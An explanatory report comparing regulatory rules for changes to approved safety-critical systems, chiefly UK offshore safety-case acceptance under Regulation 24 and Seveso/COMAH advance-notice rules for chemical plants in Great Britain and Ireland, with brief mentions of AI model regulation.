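# Prior regulatory acceptance versus notification of changes to safety-critical systems

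## What a change rule decides

A change rule sets out what the owner of an approved system must legally do before or after changing it. The owner is whoever answers to the regulator for the system, such as the operator of a plant, the manufacturer of a device or the developer of a model. Laws on offshore oil and gas installations, chemical works, nuclear reactors, medicines, medical devices and road vehicles all contain change rules, and legislators have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some change rules require the regulator's agreement before the owner makes the change. Others require the owner only to inform the regulator, before or after the change. Under the lightest rules, the owner assesses the change without involving the regulator and keeps records in case of an inspection.

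### Why changes need a rule of their own

A regulator approves a system as its owner has described it in a baseline document. This document is called a safety report at European chemical works, a final safety analysis report at US reactors, a model report for AI, and a safety case offshore. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. If the owner later fits a bigger pump or runs the process hotter, the document no longer describes the system accurately, and the approval applies to the old version.

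On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers after a bypass pipe ruptured. The company had installed the pipe in place of a cracked reactor without a full assessment or even a drawing, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a case study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The court of inquiry thought the plant itself was well designed, and its most probable explanation was that the company had introduced "a modification which destroyed its integrity", as quoted in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in The Chemical Engineer. The engineer Richard Mundy points out in the same article that few people in the industry then saw the control of changes as a discipline. It is now called management of change, the owner's internal procedure for assessing, authorising and recording changes.

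An undocumented change also undermines the assessment of the next one, because engineers start from a wrong picture of the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2022 safety guide on modifications to nuclear power plants, recommends that every affected document match the plant as modified and that every later design change start from the plant's actual state. British guidance quoted in OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* calls offshore safety cases "living" documents, with the same aim.

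The IAEA also counts changes that don't involve hardware, such as those to operating procedures, process software, staffing and safety analysis tools, as modifications that might affect safety. Halving a plant's maintenance crew could therefore count as a modification even if the equipment stays the same.

### The kinds of rule

Drug regulators have set out the options more explicitly than most other regulators, in *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019). This guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body through which regulators and manufacturers agree common guidelines, and covers changes to how a company makes and tests a medicine already on the market. It encourages regulators to match the type of communication to the risk of the change. Its categories carry over to other industries with little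 adjustment.

Prior acceptance means a change may not take effect until the regulator accepts it. Regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires this for material changes to UK offshore installations. ICH calls it prior approval and reserves it for changes risky enough to need a regulator's review first.

With advance notice, the owner must tell the regulator before making the change, and the regulator may object but need not approve it. The European Union uses such a procedure, nicknamed "tell, wait and do", for one class of minor changes to medicines. The European Medicines Agency's *Pre-notification check for Type IB Variations* (2026) explains that the company notifies the agency, waits 30 days in case the agency finds the notification unacceptable, and then makes the change without formal approval.

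With notification after the change, the owner puts the change into effect first and then tells the regulator within a set time. The same agency handles the least serious European changes this way. Owners have up to a year to report most of them and must report the rest immediately.

Under a record-keeping rule, the owner assesses and documents the change, and the regulator sees the records only on inspection.

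The remaining kind, the change plan approved in advance, moves the regulator's decision to an earlier date. The owner describes future changes and the tests they must pass, the regulator accepts the description once, and changes within it then need a lighter filing or none. Under the ICH procedure, the company first submits a protocol with the proposed change, the studies it will run, the acceptance criteria and the category of filing it wants to use afterwards. Once the regulator has approved the protocol, the company runs the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it proceeds under the agreed category. If a result does not meet them, the ordinary rule applies.

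ICH limits such plans. Before using one, the company must check that its original risk assessment still holds, and if the risk has increased, the company loses the lighter category. A plan cannot include a change that would need new clinical evidence. The company may replace a test in an approved plan, but the new test must be at least as good at detecting harm. This last condition prevents a company from getting a strict plan approved and then loosening it.

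Most regimes combine several of these kinds and use a screening test, a set of written criteria by which the owner decides whether a change needs prior acceptance. US regulations contain an elaborate test for nuclear plants. The IAEA's simpler model has three categories. The top category covers changes that could significantly affect safety or that alter the principles and conclusions on which the regulator licensed the plant. These may need prior approval. The middle category covers changes that have a minor influence on safety and leave those conclusions intact, and the operator informs the regulator of them. The bottom category covers the rest, including any change that, "even if designed or implemented incorrectly, could not affect safety". Other regulators use more categories. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2026) has four levels, from major changes, which require supplements,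 to changes that the company does not report.

### Six questions to put to any change rule

Two rules with the same label can work quite differently in practice. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. What triggers the rule? Usually it is a material change, one large enough to affect the basis on which the regulator last judged the system safe, though each regime has its own wording. ICH's approach is more itemised. The company marks certain parts of its application as "established conditions", which are legally binding, and a change to any of them means a filing; the rest is supporting information that the company can alter freely. A company that understands its process poorly has to list many inputs, such as temperatures and mixing times. One that understands it well, and monitors the product closely, can list mainly outputs and then adjust the inputs without telling anyone.

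2. Who classifies the change? Nearly always the owner does so first, since only the owner knows that a change is coming. What varies is the check on that decision. The IAEA wants someone independent to verify the initial category. HSE can dispute an offshore operator's view that a change is not material, as HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) explains. Under ICH's guideline the company proposes a category for each established condition and the regulator approves the list, so that much of the argument is over before any particular change comes up.

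3. What does the owner send? It may be a full revision of the baseline document with the alterations marked, a short form with a table of old and new wording, or nothing.

4. How long does the regulator have, and when does the clock start? The European 30 days run from the agency's acknowledgement of a valid notification, not from the day the company sends it. Agency staff check the file first, and a company that receives questions has five working days to answer a single round of them before the agency rejects all or part of the notification.

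5. What does the regulator's silence mean? Under prior acceptance, silence is a no, and the change waits. Under advance notice it works as a yes. This decides who bears the cost when the regulator is short of staff: under prior acceptance the owner loses time, while under advance notice changes go ahead that nobody at the regulator has properly read.

6. What can the regulator do afterwards? Powers range from inspecting the records to ordering the owner to revise the baseline document. A regulator can also tighten the rule itself for a careless owner. In ICH's scheme a manufacturer whose internal change control turns out to be deficient may lose access to the lighter procedures.

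### One change under each rule

Suppose a company has finished the design, tests and paperwork for a change by 1 March and submits whatever the rule requires that day. The regulator has no questions but uses all the time it is allowed.

| Kind of rule | Earliest date the change takes effect | If the regulator never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prior acceptance, three months | 1 June | The change keeps waiting |
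| Advance notice, four-week reply | 29 March | The change goes ahead on 29 March |
| Notification after the change | 1 March | The change stays in place |
| Record-keeping rule | 1 March | Nobody expected a reply |
| Change plan approved in advance, no new filing | 1 March, if the tests meet the plan's criteria | Nobody expected a reply |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is 92 days. An operator whose platform changes materially once every few years can plan for this by starting the paperwork earlier. But if a company has a new change ready every month, by 1 May the March, April and May changes are all with the regulator, and the company has had to write the April submission without knowing whether the March change will be accepted. The IAEA warns that in nuclear plants, the safety of a later modification may depend on whether the operator has already made an earlier one. In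 the monthly example, reviewers would have to judge the May change against two or more possible versions of the system.

The change plan combines immediate effect with the regulator's prior acceptance, but its date of 1 March leaves out the months the regulator spent on the plan. The plan also covers only changes that the company foresaw. If a change fails one of the plan's tests, the top row applies instead, and a full submission sent on 1 March gives a date of 1 June.

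### Two ways to get the classification wrong

Every screening test can fail in two ways. An owner can class a serious change as minor, so that it takes effect without the review it needed, or send a trivial change for review and take up time that reviewers could have spent on something dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that the owners under one regulator make 100 changes a year, five of them serious, and that each review takes ten reviewer-days. A cautious test that sends 40 changes for review might catch all five serious ones, but 350 of the 400 reviewer-days would go to trivial changes. A looser test that sends ten might catch four, with only 60 reviewer-days spent on trivial changes but one serious change a year going unreviewed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, unnecessary reviews or missed serious changes, but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information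 about each change, either from more testing or from a second person who knows something the first does not.

Flixborough contains a good example of a serious change that was missed, separate from the bypass pipe. Mundy recounts that the reactor cracked because staff had dealt with an earlier small leak by spraying the outside of the vessel with cooling water containing a nitrate-rich additive, which attacked the steel. Probably nobody thought of spraying water on a tank as a modification. Mundy doubts that even a formal procedure would have been certain to catch it, unless the reviewers had included both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how that steel corrodes. Screening criteria are of little use when nobody notices a change or no reviewer understands its effects.

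Owners also have a motive to understate a change's significance, since a change classed as minor may take effect three months sooner. Even when each change correctly passes the test, their combined effect may not. The IAEA addresses this problem with a periodic safety review, in which the operator checks whether the safety analysis still holds after all the modifications together.

The opposite error, requiring prior acceptance for trivial changes, also does harm, and it is easier to see because it shows up in the regulator's queue. ICH gives the efficient use of regulators' and companies' resources as a main reason for sorting changes by risk. Mundy, writing about procedures inside a company, adds that a slow process delays changes that would have made the plant safer and tempts people to bypass it. Both problems apply equally to a regulator's review. An owner who has waited three months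 for acceptance of a trivial change has a reason to call the next change minor.

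## Offshore installations in the UK, where a material change waits for acceptance

Operators of oil and gas installations in British waters have worked under a prior-acceptance rule since 1993. That gives three decades of evidence on how often operators use the rule, how long the regulator takes and whether accidents have fallen.

### Piper Alpha and the accepted safety case

On 6 July 1988 a hydrocarbon leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, led to a fire and explosions that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry, and according to HSE's guide to an earlier version of the law, his central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. The government put this into law in 1992. After a transition that ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run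 an installation on the UK continental shelf without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

In an offshore safety case, the operator has to show that it has adequate systems for managing safety and that it has cut, or will cut, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. The law sets that goal and leaves the means to the operator, so HSE accepts an argument about one platform with its own equipment and crew. A change to the platform can weaken that argument without breaking any technical rule.

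Under the 1992 Regulations, operators also had to submit a new case every three years. The 2005 Regulations dropped that requirement and gave each installation a single case for its whole life, according to HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020). Since then, operators have submitted material changes as they arise and reviewed the whole case every five years. This made the rule on material changes much more important. Before, HSE would receive a change wrongly classed as minor within three years, as part of the next full case. Now HSE may not see it unless an inspector looks for it or it comes up in the operator's own review.

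The current Regulations date from 2015 and implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The European Commission had modelled the directive on the British regime, so the British rules on changes stayed almost the same.

### Regulation 24, step by step

Regulation 24 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the duty holder to revise the safety case whenever appropriate. A material change to the installation always requires a revision. The duty holder is the operator of a production platform or the owner of another kind of installation, such as a drilling rig.

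If the revision makes a material change to the case, the duty holder must send the authority a copy of the current case, with the proposed revisions clearly marked, at least three months before it intends to make them. For a combined operation, in which two installations work together, six weeks is enough. The revisions are "not effective" until the notice period has ended and the authority has accepted them.

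According to HSE's *Safety Cases*, the authority here is a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. Within the partnership, HSE handles safety.

The operator must give three months' notice of a material change, but regulation 24 sets no deadline for the authority to answer, so the wait can be longer. If the authority accepts the change early, the operator must still complete the three months' notice unless the authority specifies a shorter period. Regulation 24 puts no conditions on when the authority may do so. An operator with an urgent and well-prepared change can therefore ask for a quicker timetable, but it can't skip acceptance.

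A revision that makes no material change takes effect as soon as the operator makes it, so for these revisions regulation 24 works much like a record-keeping rule. The three-month condition also doesn't apply to revisions that the authority has directed the operator to make, which come under a separate regulation. Under the Seveso rules, operators of onshore chemical plants only have to tell the regulator in advance, even for significant changes.

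### What makes a change material

Under Regulation 24, moving a production installation to work at a new location or converting one to non-production use is always a material change, but a well operation never is. Wells come under separate arrangements in the same Regulations, including schemes of independent well examination.

For everything else operators turn to guidance. HSE issued an information sheet in February 2011 because some operators were still having difficulty deciding which changes were material. Its test is whether the change is likely to alter the basis on which HSE accepted the original case. HSE says this includes any change that merits a fresh look at the risk controls, whether or not the operator ends up adjusting them. So if an operator needed new calculations to show that the existing fire protection still suffices, it can't use the result to argue that the change is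 immaterial, and HSE wants to see the calculations.

HSE's examples of changes that directly affect major accident risks include modifications or repairs to structure and equipment, a larger quantity of hydrocarbons on board, new technology or processes, new kinds of combined operation and new operational risk controls. Its examples of changes with an indirect effect include a new owner or operator with a different management system, a major change of contractor, and use of the installation beyond its original design life.

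Indirect changes can be material even when the equipment stays the same. After a sale, the platform has the same pipes and valves, but different managers decide how soon to repair them. HSE treats the sale as a possible change to the argument it accepted, because the safety case relies on the old operator's management system. Life extension can also be a material change, as when a platform designed for 25 years is still in use in year 26.

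OEUK, the industry body, acknowledges that deciding whether a change is material "can be challenging". Its guidance for production installations gives each example change a default answer on a five-point scale (yes, likely, possible, unlikely, no) and lists the factors that would move the answer up or down. Two engineers could follow this guidance properly and still disagree about a change in the middle of the scale. OEUK says the guidance is meant to ease discussion between operator and regulator, and the examples can do that without settling every case.

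The operator classifies the change first, and HSE can dispute the classification only if it hears about the change. HSE can also call in the safety case for inspection at any time and direct a revision, and it encourages operators in doubt to talk to their inspector before deciding. In 2021 HSE's inspectors and investigators identified 752 failures to comply across the industry, of which they classed 18 under management of change and 141 under maintenance, according to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022). The low figure for management of change is only weak evidence that operators control changes well, since an inspector who finds a modification that nobody assessed could easily record it under plant integrity or operating procedures.

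HSE occasionally decides for many platforms at once whether a change is material. Some fixed platforms stand low enough for an extreme wave to reach the deck, and HSE has collected severe weather action plans for all of them. According to *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)* (Wilson, 2025), the minutes of a meeting of regulators, industry bodies and unions, HSE expects operators to submit a material change wherever the safety case had not already declared such a plan. This applies even though the plans protect the crew, because a safety case that relies on a new precaution is a different argument from the one HSE accepted.

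### The five-year review

An operator must also review the whole safety case at least every five years and send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* recommends that reviewers have suitable qualifications and experience, and that some come from outside the team that runs the installation or maintains the case. The reviewers should consult the workforce's safety representatives and check whether the case still holds given new knowledge and changes on board.

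A material-change revision doesn't restart the five-year review period. If HSE accepted a platform's case on 1 March 2022 and a revision for a new compressor in June 2025, the review is still due by 1 March 2027. HSE explains that it assesses only the parts of the case that a material change affects, so its acceptance in 2025 is no evidence about the rest. If each revision restarted the period, an operator who made one material change every four years would never have to review the whole case.

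The review addresses the problem of many small changes adding up offshore. It is weaker than the three-yearly resubmission it replaced, because the operator does the reviewing and HSE receives a summary. HSE can inspect how the operator carried out the review. It can also order one early, which it says it is most likely to do if it suspects that the safety case no longer reflects the true situation on the installation. If a review leads to a revision that makes a material change, regulation 24 applies and the operator has to wait for HSE to accept it.

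### One change from decision to acceptance

Suppose an operator wants to process oil from a small neighbouring field on its existing platform. The platform needs a larger separator, the vessel that splits the incoming stream into oil, gas and water, so it will hold more oil and gas. A fire fed by the new vessel could be larger and last longer than assumed in the accepted safety case.

HSE lists an increase in hydrocarbon inventory among its examples of direct effects, so the engineers class the change as material. To argue that the extra volume is trivial, they would have to show that the crew could still reach and survive in the temporary refuge, the protected area where people wait for evacuation. That would require reworking the fire analysis, and under HSE's test a change that needs such a reappraisal is material.

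So the operator reworks the analysis, decides to add fire protection to some of the steelwork, marks up the affected chapters and tells its inspector that a submission is coming. HSE staff then follow the timetable in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021), which would run as follows if the operator submitted on 1 March.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The operator uploads the revised case to an online portal |
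| 1 | 2 March | HSE assigns staff to the case |
| 2–15 | 3–16 March | HSE makes an initial review, returns the case if it has little prospect of acceptance, and otherwise writes instructions for its specialists |
| 16–40 | 17 March–10 April | Specialists assess the revisions and raise any issues |
| 17–59 | 18 March–29 April | The operator answers, and specialists return answers that don't satisfy them |
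| 40–66 | 10 April–6 May | The assessment manager takes stock and considers whether the decision date must move |
| 18–80 | 19 March–20 May | Specialists assess the answers and complete their written assessments |
| 81–85 | 21–25 May | The assessment manager prepares a recommendation |
| 86–90 | 26–30 May | A senior decision maker accepts the revisions or refuses them |

HSE's decision is due two days before the operator's three months end on 1 June. HSE allows itself 180 days for a new production installation, twice the 90 days it allows for a material change.

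In this example, a fire specialist might ask in late March why the operator assumed a leak would last ten minutes rather than thirty. The operator has until about the end of April to justify the figure or change the design. If its answer is late or poor, the assessment manager may propose an extension, which needs the operator's agreement. Once HSE has accepted the revisions, the operator adds any clarifications it gave during the assessment and uploads a clean copy of the safety case, which becomes the baseline for the next change.

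HSE tells its specialists to stay within their instructions and says they need not reassess information it has already accepted. This keeps the work within 90 days, but the assessment will probably miss an old weakness elsewhere in the safety case unless the new separator affects it.

HSE doesn't allow concurrent submissions for the same installation. This spares reviewers from assessing overlapping changes, but if each submission takes 90 days, a platform can get only about four a year through the process. An operator with more changes than that has to bundle them, ask for shorter periods or wait. If a regulator copied this procedure for AI safety cases, as some researchers have proposed, AI developers would face the same limit.

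HSE may have little influence over the design by the time the operator makes its submission. In 1995 HSE complained that operators had sent some safety cases for new designs too late for its comments to have much effect. It recognised that this was partly unavoidable, because detail emerges only as a project develops, so a detailed submission is almost bound to be late. In the separator example, an operator that has a fully worked-out fire analysis on 1 March has probably chosen the vessel too, so changing it would be expensive if HSE asked in April whether a smaller one would do.

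### How many cases HSE assesses, and how often it refuses

HSE assessed 132 safety case submissions in 2017, 134 in 2018, 84 in 2019, 85 in 2020 and 57 in 2021. Only some of these were for material changes, since the counts include every type of submission. The two highest counts came at the end of the move to the 2015 Regulations, for which 320 installations had to get new cases accepted by July 2018.

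HSE regulates over 340 offshore installations, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*. The 57 to 85 submissions a year after the transition therefore come to roughly one per installation every four to six years, and material changes must be rarer still. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, also uses safety cases and reports revisions separately. Its *Annual Data Tables* (2026) show 94 revisions in 2025 and 752 over the ten years from 2016, or about 75 a year. In both countries the regulator handles one or two submissions a week.

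Each assessment involves a fair number of people. HSE's procedure has separate roles for a co-ordinator, an assessment manager, a case manager, topic assessors, the managers who check the assessors' work and a decision maker, and the environmental regulator's staff also take part. HSE recovers its costs from the industry. For the move to the 2015 Regulations it charged about £8,100 per installation, £2.6 million in all, while operators spent around £130,000 per installation on their own work. Those figures are for reassessing cases against a new law, and a single material change may well cost less, but they suggest that the regulator's fee is a small part of the total, about 6 per cent here. The operator's larger costs are the analysis and, for a profitable change, the three months' delay.

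Outright refusals are hard to find. HSE's first evaluation of the regime, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), covers the period when every existing installation had to get its first case accepted. By the end of March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 cases. Operators could ask HSE's governing body to review a refusal, but no dispute had gone that far. HSE had sent operators 588 formal notes raising issues that had to be settled, or might have to be, before acceptance, and operators had resolved 545 of them. After HSE told one rig owner that it had failed to show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, the owner withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK.

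The current procedure also lets weak submissions avoid a refusal. HSE can return one in the first fortnight, or the operator can agree to an extension while it repairs its argument. A low refusal count could therefore reflect either demanding or lenient assessment. If HSE and its partner no longer think an operator is capable of working safely, they can notify the licensing authority, which must then terminate the operator's appointment. This had happened once by 2020.

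### Whether acceptance has reduced accidents

HSE tried to estimate the effect in 1995. It compared the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements in thirteen safety cases that contained enough numbers. Expected deaths across the installations fell from four a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction.

That estimate came from risk models, not accident records, and HSE had picked the thirteen cases because they contained usable data. HSE thought the improvement was very probably due to a combination of causes, including new technology, other legislation and what companies had done on their own after Piper Alpha. The estimate also concerns getting a first case accepted, so it provides little evidence on whether making later changes wait for acceptance adds anything.

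Leak records are firmer evidence, because disasters like Piper Alpha start with hydrocarbon releases. The Engineer's *Offshore oil industry receives safety warning from HSE* reports that major and significant releases rose from a combined 61 in one year to 85 in the next, 2009–10. HSE's later figures show 47 in 2012 and 16 in 2021. HSE's published release rates imply that production fell by only about 13 per cent between 2012 and 2021, so a shrinking industry doesn't account for the drop. The acceptance rule for material changes was essentially the same in 2009–10 and 2021, so something else explains the drop, most likely how well companies maintained their equipment.

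Four people died in offshore accidents within HSE's remit between 2012 and 2021, none of them in a fire or explosion. Every UK installation is under the same rule, so there are no exempt platforms to compare them with, and the closest substitute is a foreign regime. After Deepwater Horizon, an independent panel under Professor Geoffrey Maitland concluded that British regulation already had key features that the American regime had lacked at the time. That is an expert judgement about two whole systems, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the change rule.

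More recent evidence points to deterioration of plant and safety barriers, a risk that a change rule doesn't cover. HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025) records that HSE told the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating, and later inspected a sample of production operators to see how they had responded. An article in the trade magazine HSM, *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*, reports that HSE found improvements in leadership, but also that cumulative risk was still a challenge and that companies were prepared to accept more degradation in the barriers against major accidents. In November 2025 HSE attributed about 60 to 65 per cent of reportable releases to the condition of the plant, according to Wilson's minutes.

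A corroding pipe or a fire pump that waits months for repair changes the installation, just as a new separator does. But nobody decides to make these changes, so nobody classes them as material and sends them to HSE. HSE has to catch them through inspection and the five-yearly review. Recent inspection scores are not reassuring. Moore (2025), in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, reports that inspectors rated 30 per cent of the topics they checked in 2024 as poor or worse.

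### The complaint about paperwork

Operators have complained about the paperwork since the regime began. For the 1995 evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed 78 managers in 25 companies and found a widespread feeling that preparing and submitting cases was unduly bureaucratic. One respondent objected to writing a separate case for each of several installations of identical design. Some sceptics in the industry thought the paperwork had brought no real gain. By the end of 1995, companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying, including physical improvements as well as documents.

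HSE's own analysis gives the sceptics some support. In a limited sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of the issues that HSE raised led to tangible improvements in equipment or management systems. Another 45 per cent led the operator to explain its argument more clearly, and the other 45 per cent ended when the operator supplied more information.

HSE replied that this counts only the improvements made after submission. An operator who knows that specialists will probe its case has a strong reason to find and fix the weak points beforehand. HSE thought this indirect effect might be as great as the direct one or greater, but admitted that it couldn't easily quantify it. The interviews give some support for an indirect effect. Nine of the 21 operators and rig owners said the Regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and one manager said the Regulations had "forced us to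 go back to first principles". The 10 per cent also included some serious work. Operators replaced six mooring lines on one floating platform and agreed to add heat protection to the route to the lifeboats on a drilling rig. Individual changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

The reply is convincing for a first safety case, which made many companies write down their reasoning for the first time. It is less convincing for later revisions, because an operator on its sixth material change already knows what HSE's specialists will ask and can answer without going back to first principles.

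People were still making this complaint when HSE reviewed the 2015 Regulations. Operators, safety representatives and inspectors broadly agreed that the regime was the most effective way to control major accident hazards (95 per cent of industry respondents and 93 per cent of inspectors). These respondents worked within the system, but they also criticised it. They said that safety cases were becoming so long and repetitive that they were losing their effectiveness and were no use for sharing with the workforce. They also said that inspectors and specialists gave inconsistent opinions and raised formal issues unrelated to major hazards. HSE recommended keeping the Regulations as they were and set up a group to improve its guidance and assessment.

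Long safety cases are a particular problem for a rule on changes, because an operator that installs a larger separator has to find every passage that assumes the old one. If the case describes the process in four places and the engineers correct only three, the case HSE accepts will be an incorrect baseline for the next change.

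## Seveso chemical plants, where the regulator is told in advance

HSE also regulates chemical works and fuel depots on land, but their operators usually only have to inform HSE before changing a plant. This rule comes from *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. The directive is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976. It excludes offshore oil and gas.

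The Directive puts sites into two tiers according to the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. The operator of a lower-tier site sends the authority a notification listing the substances, quantities and activities on the site, and writes a policy for preventing major accidents. The operator of an upper-tier site must also produce a safety report, which is the baseline document here. In it, the operator must show that they have identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them.

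Under the Seveso rules, the operator of a new upper-tier plant sends the regulator its report and hears back before starting up. This resembles prior approval but is not the same. The rules for changing a plant that is already running are weaker.

### What the Directive requires before a change

Under Article 7(4), the operator must inform the authority in advance of any significant change in the quantity, nature or physical form of a dangerous substance, or in the processes that use it. The operator must also give advance notice of closing the site and of any modification that "could have significant consequences in terms of major-accident hazards".

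Article 11 requires the operator, before such a modification, to review the notification, the prevention policy, the safety management system and the safety report, update them where necessary, and inform the authority of the details.

Neither article sets a minimum period of notice or mentions a reply from the regulator. On the wording alone, an operator could start up the modified plant the day after sending its updates. Offshore, it would have to give three months' notice and then wait for acceptance.

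Article 10(6) of the Directive obliges the authority to examine a safety report and give the operator its conclusions within a reasonable period. That duty applies before an operator starts building or running a new site, when older sites send in their reports under the 2012 rules, and after the operator's five-yearly and other reviews. The list doesn't mention updates for modifications under Article 11. An authority might argue that a modification also counts as a review "at the initiative of the operator", which is on the list. But that would only oblige the authority to reply, and the operator still wouldn't have to wait for it.

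A change in a site's stock of dangerous substances falls under the rule for new sites if it moves the site from the lower tier to the upper tier, because Article 3(5) then counts the site as a "new establishment". The operator must submit a safety report a reasonable time before the modification, and the authority must send the operator its conclusions before operation begins.

Under Article 19, the authority must prohibit the use of a plant, or any part of it, if the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient". It may also do so if the operator hasn't sent the required information on time, so an operator that skips the notice risks a shutdown.

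The change may also need a planning decision. Article 13 requires member states to control these modifications through land-use planning, and Article 15 gives the public concerned a chance to comment on significant ones before the decision. But planners mainly decide whether the plant is tolerable next to its neighbours.

| Provision | What happens | Does the change wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(4) | The operator informs the authority of a significant change | Only until the operator has sent the information |
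| Article 11 | The operator reviews its documents and sends the updates | Only until the operator has sent them |
| Article 10(6) | The authority gives its conclusions on a safety report | In effect yes, if the change takes the site into the upper tier |
| Articles 13 and 15 | Planners decide, after hearing the public | Yes, where national planning law requires a decision |
| Article 19 | The authority prohibits use | Only if the authority steps in |

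The rules on land and offshore differ most when the regulator has doubts. Offshore, HSE can withhold acceptance, but under Seveso the modification goes ahead unless the authority finds a serious deficiency, which is harder to establish than a doubt. Article 5 helps the authority a little by requiring the operator to be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures.

### Great Britain: some changes in stock wait for a reply

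Great Britain put the Directive into law through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, known as COMAH. The authority under COMAH is HSE (or the nuclear regulator at nuclear sites) together with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales.

Regulation 6, which applies to operators of all establishments, repeats the duty to notify significant changes in advance. Regulation 10 requires an upper-tier operator to review its safety report before any modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards, and to send any revision to the authority "in advance of the proposed modification" (regulation 10(5)). Neither the Directive nor regulation 10 requires the operator to wait for an answer.

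The rule is lighter still for changes to the safety management system. If a change could have significant consequences, the operator reviews the safety report afterwards and sends the regulator any revision without delay. This is notification after the change, whereas a similar change offshore may need acceptance.

Regulation 9(7) is stricter. An operator must not make "any modifications leading to a change in the inventory of dangerous substances" until it has received the authority's conclusions on its safety report. This rule applies only where regulation 9(2)(a) does, which means only to new establishments. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* define an establishment as new if it was built or began operating on or after 1 June 2015, or if a change in its stock brought it under the Regulations or moved it to the other tier on or after that date.

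HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* gives the example of a lower-tier site that holds 10 tonnes of acetylene and 20 tonnes of other highly flammable gases. The upper-tier threshold is 50 tonnes for each, so the site's total is 10/50 + 20/50 = 0.6. A site enters the upper tier when its total reaches 1. If the operator increased the other gases to 35 tonnes, the total would be 0.9, so the site would stay in the lower tier and the operator would notify the authority and go ahead. At 40 tonnes the total would be 1.0, and the operator would have to write a safety report, send it in and wait for the conclusions. Going from 35 to 40 tonnes could add months, which gives the operator a good reason to stop at 35.

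Read literally, the definition makes an operator's duty to wait depend on when the plant opened. Suppose two upper-tier plants, one opened in 2014 and the other in 2016, each add the same tank this year. The older plant is an existing establishment, so its operator sends a revised report and carries on. The Regulations set no date at which a new establishment stops being new, so on a literal reading the operator of the 2016 plant has to wait. On a narrower reading, the bar covers only the change in stock that makes a site new. This would remove the difference and seems more sensible, though the text doesn't clearly say so.

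Even under regulation 9(7), the operator must wait for the authority's conclusions but doesn't need its acceptance. Once it has the conclusions, it may proceed unless the authority prohibits operation under regulation 23, the British version of Article 19. According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the authority has to give its conclusions "in a reasonable time period", but the Regulations don't set a number of days. A slow authority therefore delays an operator subject to regulation 9(7), but not one that only has to send a revision under regulation 10(5).

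### Ireland: a reply within four weeks

Ireland's rules implement the same Directive and are also called COMAH, but they give the regulator a larger role in changes to existing plants. The operator must inform the Health and Safety Authority (HSA) early enough for it to review the modification. If HSA requires extra safety measures first, the operator can't proceed without them. If HSA refers the change to the planning authority, the operator has to wait for the planners.

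HSA's *Guidance on 'Significant Modifications' Under the COMAH Regulations* (2023) sets out a quantitative procedure for this. The operator first works out, without counting any new safeguards, whether the change would make the worst accident reach further, affect more people or affect them more severely. If not, the operator fills in a one-page log and keeps the supporting documents for three years in case an inspector asks for them. HSA's example of a change unlikely to need more than this is a new pump in an area that already has several.

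If the answer is yes, the operator estimates the risk of death after the change and sends HSA its updated documents. HSA then commits to responding within four weeks. It charges at least €1,800, which covers the first three days of assessment, and at most €6,000, which would cover ten days at the same daily rate. In Great Britain the authority recovers the full cost of the time it spends.

The answer depends mostly on the yearly risk of death to one person.

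| Yearly risk of death after the change | On the site | Outside the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | HSA permits the change | HSA permits the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | HSA permits it if the operator shows that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | HSA refers it to the planners if extra measures can't bring the risk below 1 in a million |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | HSA rejects it, unless it lowers an even higher existing risk | As in the row above |

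If all the neighbours are industrial, the limit outside the fence rises to 5 in a million. HSA tolerates on-site risks of up to 1 in 1,000 at existing plants, but it holds changes to a standard ten times stricter because the Directive commits operators to continuous improvement.

These figures apply to the total risk after the change, so an operator that made ten small changes in a row would have to count the effect of all ten in the last application. This only partly addresses the problem of small changes adding up, because a separate test, for accidents that could kill many people at once, applies to the increase from each change.

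### One tank, two liquids

The examples in the Irish guidance are fictitious, but HSA works through them in full. In the first, an operator wants to store toxic liquid Y in a tank that has held toxic liquid X, without changing the equipment or the volume. If the tank leaks, the liquid collects in the bund, a walled area around the tank, and the vapour drifts outwards.

| | Liquid X | Liquid Y |
|---|---|---|
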